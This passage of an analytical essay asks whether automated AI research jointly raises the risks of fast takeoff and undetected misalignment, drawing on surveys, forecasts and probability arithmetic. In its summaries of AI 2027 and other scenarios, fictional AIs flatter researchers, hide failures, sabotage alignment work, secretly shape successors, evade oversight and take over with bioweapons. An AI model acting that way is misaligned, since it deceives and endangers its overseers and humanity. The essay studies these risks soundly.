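Most AI research gives people far more time than the Air France crew had. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, so a reviewer with a week to study an experiment is in a much better position than a startled pilot. But people could still be under time pressure if agents attacked a company's own systems, or if a new model arrived every few weeks. The flash crash suggests that an automatic stop can work in sudden incidents where a person would be too slow. An automatic stop for bad research is harder to design, because no simple measure, like a price limit, shows that a conclusion about alignment is wrong.

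The research on complacency applies more directly to AI research, because reviewers have other work to do and most of what they approve is probably sound. They could become less attentive as agents improve, which fits the experiments where people who had AI write their code understood it less well. AI researchers are also losing some hands-on practice. They could maintain it by occasionally running experiments without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators spend part of each shift on manual control.

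Misalignment in automated AI research could be harder to detect than these earlier failures. At Knight and on Air France 447, people knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, though not what it was. A misaligned model might give no such sign. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She was writing about machines with no aims of their own, and a model that hid its aims would be harder to catch. The nearest precedent is Thompson's back door, which needed a human attacker.

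Engineers use existing compilers and chips to develop the next ones, but the machines did not carry out the research themselves in any of these cases. The cases therefore provide evidence about how checks work or fail, but almost none about whether takeoff would be fast.

### The problem with memorable disasters

People remember Knight because it nearly went bankrupt, and they can study it in detail because a regulator investigated. No regulator would publish a detailed account of a broker where a second technician noticed that a server had been missed. If a thousand companies automated something and three had disasters, someone who read excellent reports on all three would learn how such disasters happen, but not that only 0.3% of the companies had one.

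The BEA also studied earlier flights on which the same family of aircraft lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Those crews often doubted the stall warning too, but they didn't crash. Flying also became much safer during the decades when autopilots took over most of the work.

The successes are also a biased sample. Programmers abandon compilers that make too many mistakes, so the ones they still use look better than compilers in general.

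These cases are also a biased sample, because people can learn only from failures they survive. Exchanges strengthened their trading halts after the flash crash, and Intel expanded its use of formal proof after the Pentium flaw. Automation in these industries looks manageable partly because people could still investigate and fix the cause after the worst failures, which they could not do after an AI takeover.

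## Expert forecasts and takeover scenarios

No AI takeover has happened, so evidence about how one might happen comes from researchers' expectations and detailed scenarios. Many researchers think automating AI research is dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it will happen and how fast AI would then progress. Their forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do and rarely address whether people will still be able to check it.

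### What researchers worry about

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Eighteen experts worried that automated AI research would amplify every other risk from AI, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The second worry is close to the claim that automated research would cause both a fast takeoff and weaker checks on alignment. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

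Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 cited technical limits as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups have incentives that favour their own view. Companies have investors to impress, although one company researcher had also watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, in which talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a person's reputation.

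The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on related topics, and found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. People who agree to discuss automated research for an hour probably take it more seriously than people who don't reply.

### Why new data may not settle the argument

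The Georgetown workshop found no consensus on whether AI progress would speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues noticed that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. These models also differ in what happens to the people doing the research:

| Model | Pace of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | Involvement and understanding fall towards zero |
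| Fizzle | Levels off fairly early, although automation keeps increasing | Shrinks as AI does more of the work |
| Amdahl's law | Manageable, because some tasks resist automation | People stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Possibly very fast | People stay central, because progress keeps requiring new kinds of work from them |

Only the explosion scenario combines fast progress with a loss of human understanding. In the fizzle scenario, a company could lose track of its own research without a fast takeoff. In the expanding pie scenario, progress could be very fast while people remain central to the work.

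Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will show which model of AI progress is right, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. In 2025, for example, AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software tools. When AI automates another task, a sceptic can reply that the task was unusually easy to describe and score.

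This may be too pessimistic, since some prominent forecasts changed within days in response to METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. But the clearest example is the AI Futures Project, which already expected fast progress.

### How soon could AI do the research alone?

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. He bases the estimate on many benchmarks. On one that tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's published results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder one, in which AI trains small models to perform better, the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts trained.

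He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but argues that it may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Clark also worries that small failures of alignment could compound. If a technique works 99.9% of the time in each generation of models, the chance that it has worked every time is 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody catches any failures. Automation could make that assumption more realistic, because it would shorten the time between generations and leave fewer people to catch them.

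In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave earlier dates. They all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

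They used several methods:

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of each task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each benchmark point adds to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
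| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and METR's study of a single company influenced the forecasters more than any other source. The February date also moves later if the simulations must match a smaller AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

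Others who take fast progress seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. But he also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

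### A forecast that missed in both directions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for it, but their median dates were later. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten.

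The date in the AI 2027 scenario looked too early at first. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

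Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI's contribution to research speed was well behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts calculated from the group's figures that this contribution had reached only 17% of the prediction. It objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. In reply, one of the forecasters pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

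The forecasts then began to look too late. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates only slightly earlier. By November, they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it did five months later in the scenario.

AI's effect on research speed had therefore gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months. Some of that swing comes from measurement, since the February shortfall arose mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Forecasts that move this much are a poor guide to the exact year, but because they have erred in both directions, it is hard to dismiss the early dates as a fixed bias towards speed.

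### How *AI 2027* gets from faster research to takeover

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI. In the table, research speed means how fast AI algorithms improve compared with people working without AI:

| System | Research speed | What staff can follow | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5 times | People manage it closely | It flatters researchers and hides a failure in contrived tests |
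| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 times | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | It might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 times | A day of its work takes people several days to check | It covers up failures, though less often as training continues |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 times | Staff can barely follow along | It seems to be sabotaging alignment research |
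| Agent-5, November 2027 | Not given | People can read its code but can't understand it | It makes sure that none appear |

These speeds are for algorithms alone, and a fourfold speed-up there only roughly doubles the overall pace of AI progress.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the clearest example of a shared cause comes in March 2027, when thousands of copies of Agent-2, working as automated researchers, help discover a way for models to think in streams of numbers instead of written words. The discovery speeds up progress by making the next model, Agent-3, more capable. It also makes Agent-3 harder to check, because people can no longer read its reasoning.

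OpenBrain then uses older models to supervise newer ones, which keeps the workload manageable until Agent-4 becomes as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3 is for people. Also, when Agent-3 starts to deceive people less often, staff can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4's misalignment has a different cause. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, the training process can't separate honesty from the appearance of honesty. A company that had automated far less of its research could make the same mistake. Automation affects the next generation's aims more directly, because Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

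### One vote and two endings

Researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, and some of the copies get better at alignment work. The researchers begin to suspect that Agent-4 was deliberately sabotaging this work and that the noise disrupted the sabotage. Tools that read its internals also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that are unrelated to its work. A whistleblower leaks the evidence. In October, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

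In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 explains its research in needlessly confusing ways, because people could use clear explanations to align it. Its successor gains the trust of the company and then of the government. In 2030, the AI systems that control most of the economy kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

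In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about the same research and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English.

Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. It is still misaligned, but people would notice if it tried to plot anything substantial. Researchers learn enough from reading its thoughts to train an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so switching models has set OpenBrain back roughly three months. OpenBrain loses its lead but regains it because the government has given it most of its American rivals' computing power.

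People don't keep up for long in this ending either. By February, Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200 and is no longer fully transparent. AI systems write most of the safety case for its successor, and the human researchers disagree about whether the successor is aligned. In the story it is, but they have no way to be sure. The slowdown gives people a few months when they can understand their AI, and the good outcome depends on that being enough time.

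### Assumed or derived?

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team forecast takeoff speed but had no comparable forecast for alignment. The team wrote the AIs as misaligned mainly because most members already expected misalignment. Lifland says he is confused about how likely alignment is to go well.

*AI 2027* therefore explains only part of the link between fast takeoff and weaker checks on alignment. It describes how faster research could make misalignment harder to detect, but it assumes that misalignment is likely. It also relies on assumptions about how long people take to check a day of Agent-3's work and how close the Chinese company is. If checking took an hour or the Chinese company were two years behind, the same events could lead to a much safer outcome.

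Lifland has sketched a more detailed simulation that would track, at each step, a model's aims, what tests revealed about them, what the developers believed and how they responded. It could show how the speed of AI progress affects the chance that developers miss a misaligned system. He thinks it would be little use without a good way to estimate how likely a given training process is to produce misalignment, and nobody has one.

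### Other ways the story could go

Other scenarios have different weak points. In January 2026, Steven Veld published the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which begins with three leading American companies instead of one. In it, one AI lets it appear that China has stolen it.

Lifland now thinks a close race between companies is more likely than the single leader in *AI 2027*. Having more companies in the race could add pressure to hurry, but it could also provide more AI systems to watch for rogue ones. Whether this makes people safer depends partly on whether the companies' AIs tend to be misaligned together, and Lifland is unsure whether they do.

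Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) describes a more open attack. As Lifland recalls it, an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Agent-4 stays inside its company because it can get more computing power and influence there than by escaping, as long as people trust it. A takeover like Agent-4's requires alignment checks to keep failing for years, whereas an open attack needs them to fail only until it begins. After that, its success depends more on whether people can respond in time.

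The European think tank CFG warns in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* that AI research could squeeze years of progress into months and "could also outstrip human oversight". CFG presents this shared cause as a possibility but does not estimate how strong it is.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, describes a world in which countries keep the kind of international agreement that Lifland favours. If everyone kept such an agreement, AI could do much of the research without necessarily causing a fast takeoff, so a political choice would weaken the coupling.

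Such an agreement would be hard to reach. While writing *AI 2027*, the team tried to create an ending with a slowdown longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. A scenario in which countries cooperate can show what cooperation would achieve, but the claim that they would cooperate needs separate evidence.

### Does the detail make it too convincing?

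A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be exactly right. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Some details in *AI 2027* are much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalls giving the specific aims of its AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

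He accepts that the exact story is unlikely, but he replies that any real future will also contain many unlikely details, and that specific claims give people something to dispute or build on. The team tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in the rest. They wrote two endings partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate the team's confidence.

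Choosing the most likely event at every step would also produce a misleading story. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the more likely option would never include one, even though the chance of at least one in three years is 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises.

This is a good defence of details that the writers could replace. People could still have lost control if the AIs had used a different weapon or had slightly different aims. The defence doesn't work as well for details that the takeover depends on. The race ending would not have followed if Agent-4 had been aligned, if people had understood the warning signs in time, or if two committee members had changed their votes. *AI 2027* shows how the conditions for a takeover could occur together, but readers still have to estimate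 a probability for each condition to judge how likely the takeover is.

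## How a shared cause changes the joint probability

Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for a takeover gives their joint probability only if the conditions are independent, meaning that learning one is true wouldn't change the estimates for the others. If automated research makes both a fast takeoff and undetected misalignment more likely, those two conditions aren't independent, and the product will be too low.

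The rule that always holds, for any premises A, B and C, is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If A is fast takeoff and B is undetected misalignment, P(B given A) is the probability of undetected misalignment in a future where takeoff is fast. If automated research makes both more likely, this probability is higher than the overall probability of undetected misalignment.

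### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the arithmetic works. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that companies automate AI research with little human review. The three premises of the takeover scenario have these probabilities:

| | Automation with little human review | Otherwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Undetected misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
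| Failed response | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Suppose also that the premises are independent within each column. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 500 have automation with little review. Takeoff is fast in 300 of those, 150 of the 300 also have undetected misalignment, and the response fails in 105 of the 150. In the other 500 futures, takeoff is fast in 50, five of those also have undetected misalignment, and the response fails in one or two of the five.

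Fast takeoff and undetected misalignment therefore occur together in 155 of 1,000 futures, a probability of 0.155. Multiplying their overall probabilities, 0.35 and 0.30, gives only 0.105. The probability that all three premises hold is 0.107, while multiplying their overall probabilities gives 0.053. The shared cause raises the probability of the pair by about half and doubles the probability of all three.

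For two premises, a short formula gives the size of the error:

p × (1 − p) × (increase in A) × (increase in B)

Here p is the probability of the shared cause, and each increase is how much the cause adds to that premise's probability. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, which is the difference between 0.155 and 0.105.

The formula shows that a shared cause can have little effect on the joint probability. Suppose automation with little review raised the probability of fast takeoff only from 0.3 to 0.4, and the probability of undetected misalignment only from 0.25 to 0.35. The overall probabilities would still be 0.35 and 0.30, but the joint probability would be 0.1075, barely above their product of 0.105. The claim about a shared cause is therefore important only if both effects are large.

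The error is also small if the shared cause is almost certain. If p were 0.9 in the original example, the joint probability of the two premises would be 0.271, and multiplying their overall probabilities would give 0.253. The danger would be greater than before, but a forecaster nearly sure of automation would already have included most of its effect in each separate estimate.

The example leaves out a simpler link, which is that a fast takeoff itself gives people less time to check for misalignment. Suppose that, under automation with little review, the probability of undetected misalignment were 0.6 when takeoff was fast and 0.35 when it wasn't. The average would still be 0.5, but the joint probability of the two premises would rise from 0.155 to 0.185.

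### What happens if AI checking works

Now suppose that AI reviewers are good enough that undetected misalignment has a probability of 0.1 whether or not people review the research. Automation still makes a fast takeoff much more likely, but it no longer changes the probability of undetected misalignment, so the two premises become independent. Their joint probability is 0.35 × 0.1, or 0.035, less than a quarter of the original 0.155.

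Automation would still be a shared cause in the scenario as a whole, because it would make both a fast takeoff and a failed response more likely. The joint probability of all three premises would be 0.0225, compared with 0.0175 from multiplying their individual probabilities.

If AI reviewers were better than the people they replaced, multiplying the overall probabilities could overstate the joint probability instead of understating it. If the probability of undetected misalignment were 0.05 under automation and 0.1 otherwise, the probability of it coinciding with a fast takeoff would be 0.02, but multiplying the overall figures would give 0.026. Someone who is confident in AI checking can therefore accept that automation speeds up takeoff and still reject the claim that it also makes undetected misalignment more likely.

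### How far the correction can go

However strong the shared cause is, the scenario can't be more probable than its least likely premise. In the original example, that premise is undetected misalignment, at 0.30, so the true probability of the takeover scenario could be at most 5.7 times the naive estimate of 0.053. Someone who thinks undetected misalignment has a 1% chance can't reach a 10% chance of this scenario by arguing that the premises are correlated.

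The correction can be far larger for a long list of unlikely events. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the safeguards always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI through training or design, and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail for the same reasons, such as an extreme or sudden gain in capabilities, or developers being unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to make a system safe. A fast takeoff in a competitive industry could involve both. However, their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might still work when training methods fail.

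### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI takeover in stages is by Carlsmith, who later wrote about automating alignment research. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Estimate |
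|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would involve | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
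| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also tried low and high values for each premise and got results from about 1% to about 40%, so he warns against relying on the exact number.

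Carlsmith's method already allows for shared causes because each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the invented example, the probability of undetected misalignment given a fast takeoff is 0.155/0.35, or 0.443. The probability of a failed response given both is 0.687. Multiplying 0.35 × 0.443 × 0.687 gives the correct joint probability, 0.107, even though automation does not appear in the calculation.

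The conditional probabilities are hard to judge. A forecaster should raise her estimate of undetected misalignment from 0.30 to 0.443 given a fast takeoff, but she could easily leave it nearer 0.30. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may not adequately imagine how much the earlier premises would change their minds, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

None of the six premises is about automated research or a fast takeoff, and Carlsmith argues that serious risks could arise without a fast takeoff. He discusses automation when he considers whether people could correct AI systems that had begun to seek power. If AI increasingly automates its own development, he says, capabilities could rise too quickly for the world to learn from early failures. That would mainly affect the fifth premise. But automation could also raise his estimates for several other premises, because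 it could make powerful AI arrive sooner, and weaker checks could make a misaligned system look safe enough to use.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his argument using a forecast that Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

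Yudkowsky criticizes the 25%. A candidate who had already won four stages was probably much stronger than Silver had assumed, and therefore more likely to win the remaining ones. Trump's eventual success doesn't prove that 2% was too low in 2015, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people multiply absolute probabilities when they should use conditional ones. Even when they try to use conditional ones, an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one would. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

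Jeff Kaufman estimated in stages how likely cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he gave little weight to the worry that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

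Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that his own first attempt had too many categories for unspecified failures. But he thinks stages make people consider what has to happen, and he notes that businesses routinely use them to predict how many website visitors will become customers. Those businesses can measure each step, though, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

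This defends the method well, though not any particular set of numbers. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, but Yudkowsky has found a common mistake in how people choose them. Forecasters can make this mistake less often by naming the likely shared causes before they choose the probabilities.

### Soares's criticism and his own estimate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, applied Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the overall probability will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, so Soares suspects it comes mostly from the multi-stage format.

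Carlsmith had also given a three-premise version, which again came to about 5%. Soares guessed 85%, 95% and 95% for the same premises, or 77% overall. Most of the difference comes from their views about AI. Soares thinks alignment is much harder than Carlsmith does, and he doubts that people would learn enough from an early disaster.

Soares also argues that if the first surprising stages of a forecast come true, some underlying force has probably made all the stages more likely. In the invented example, that force is automation with little review. Its probability is 0.5 before anything happens, 0.86 given a fast takeoff, and 0.97 given both a fast takeoff and undetected misalignment.

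Carlsmith replied that some predictions need many separate things to happen. His example is a claim that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make underlying causes "into premises in themselves". He suggested fast takeoff and society's general incompetence as examples of such causes.

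He also doubted that everything in the argument is connected, because the difficulty of alignment seemed to him mostly unrelated to when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. This is a reasonable objection to treating misalignment itself as a result of fast progress. It applies less well to undetected misalignment, because automation could reduce how much people check for it without making alignment any harder.

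Carlsmith did partly accept one of the criticisms. He said he had been thinking about raising his estimate for the fifth premise, because a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage would be more likely to lose control altogether.

### Is ruin disjunctive?

Soares thinks Carlsmith has the structure of the argument backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, written as So8res (2022), he argues that survival needs many things to go right, so any one of many failures could lead to ruin. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work of human scientists and engineers, and ruin means that it destroys humanity's future. He says society has to give a careful developer enough time, researchers have to solve alignment, and the developer has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes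 above 90%.

If any one of several failures would be enough for ruin, a shared cause makes ruin less likely, provided each failure's own probability stays the same. Suppose there are ten possible failures, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. If they always occur together, it is only 10%. Correlation makes ruin more likely when it would take the failure of all ten safeguards to cause it.

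Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly because a society competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. Suppose survival requires ten things to go right, each with a 50% chance overall. If they are independent, the chance of survival is about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of survival is about 12%. Soares agrees that survival is more likely than the product of the conditions' probabilities, but he sees little sign of such competence and cites the American government's response to COVID-19.

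Readers replied that Soares's list also leaves out assumptions that ruin depends on. One pointed out that he never states, as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another said he had omitted the possibilities of a slow takeoff and of a huge effort after an early warning. Carlsmith had made a related point about an earlier list, in which Soares gave three conditions for survival. Carlsmith argued that people might survive even if one of them failed, for example because a research community that wasn't very competent could still solve an easy version of alignment.

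The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing separate routes to an outcome can inflate its probability, just as splitting it into required stages can deflate it. By Soares's arithmetic, moderate estimates for six separate routes push the total towards 63 in 64. A forecaster can therefore get a low or a high answer by choosing whether the outcome or its opposite has to satisfy all the conditions.

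Under the same assumptions, the probability that none of the three bad things happens in the invented example is 0.31, but multiplying the overall figures gives 0.23. The shared cause makes it more likely that all three happen and also that none do, because the dangers are concentrated in the futures with automation and little review.

### Has anyone estimated this cause separately?

No published estimate appears to isolate automated research as a common cause of fast takeoff and undetected misalignment. Such an estimate would need at least five numbers: the probability of automation with little human review, and the probabilities of fast takeoff and of undetected misalignment, each with and without that automation.

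Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast progress would be once AI automates AI research. They put the chance that ten or more years of progress would happen in one year at about 20%. Their estimates help in assessing the probability of a fast takeoff given automation, but not the probability of undetected misalignment.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into the probabilities of transformative AI arriving, of an AI takeover, and of misalignment given a takeover. It also argues that growth could explode only if AI took over decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit progress. This connects speed with a loss of control, but the breakdown doesn't include a separate probability for automated research.

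An older model, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), has the opposite limitation. It uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. All its routes to catastrophe involve AI that repeatedly improves itself, so the model can't show how much lower the risk would be without self-improvement.

More recent work recognises dependence but doesn't measure it between fast takeoff and weaker checks on alignment. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a rapid catastrophe as a chain of six conditions, and says that people who disagree about fast takeoff disagree about which condition is implausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly avoids treating the routes to disaster as independent, but the function it uses to combine them is a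 placeholder and doesn't produce a probability.

This is partly because dependence is hard to model. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, though this is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Experts would have to judge most of these relationships with very little data.

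*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for a shared cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others, so the model makes the steps depend on the AI's benchmark scores. A model of takeover risk could treat automation with little review the same way.

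Automated research feeds back on itself, and Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't directly represent feedback loops. Modellers could instead give each generation of AI its own set of variables, but they would then need probabilities for every generation.

### One measure can lower several premises

Intervening on a shared cause can also reduce several risks at once. In the invented example, suppose a law halved the probability of automation with little review, from 0.5 to 0.25. The probability of fast takeoff would fall from 0.35 to 0.225, undetected misalignment from 0.30 to 0.20, and failed response from 0.50 to 0.40. The probability of all three together would fall by about half, from 0.107 to 0.055.

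Ignoring the shared cause exaggerates the law's proportional benefit. Multiplying the overall probabilities gives 0.053 before the law and 0.018 after it, a fall of two-thirds. The true fall is smaller because the law makes the dangerous futures less likely without making any of them less dangerous.

A measure that made those futures less dangerous could achieve more. Suppose companies still automated research but had to let people examine the training data and approve each large training run. This would slow research, catch some flaws and leave more time to respond. If these requirements cut the probabilities of the three premises under automation from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.5, the joint probability would fall to 0.02, about a fifth of the original. Halving only the probability of undetected misalignment under automation would leave the joint probability at 0.054.

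Relying on one measure is risky, though, because if it fails, every premise becomes more likely again at the same time. Dung and Mai therefore argue that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the main safeguard. If the main safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that always fails with it leaves the chance of both failing at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time reduces that chance to 3%.
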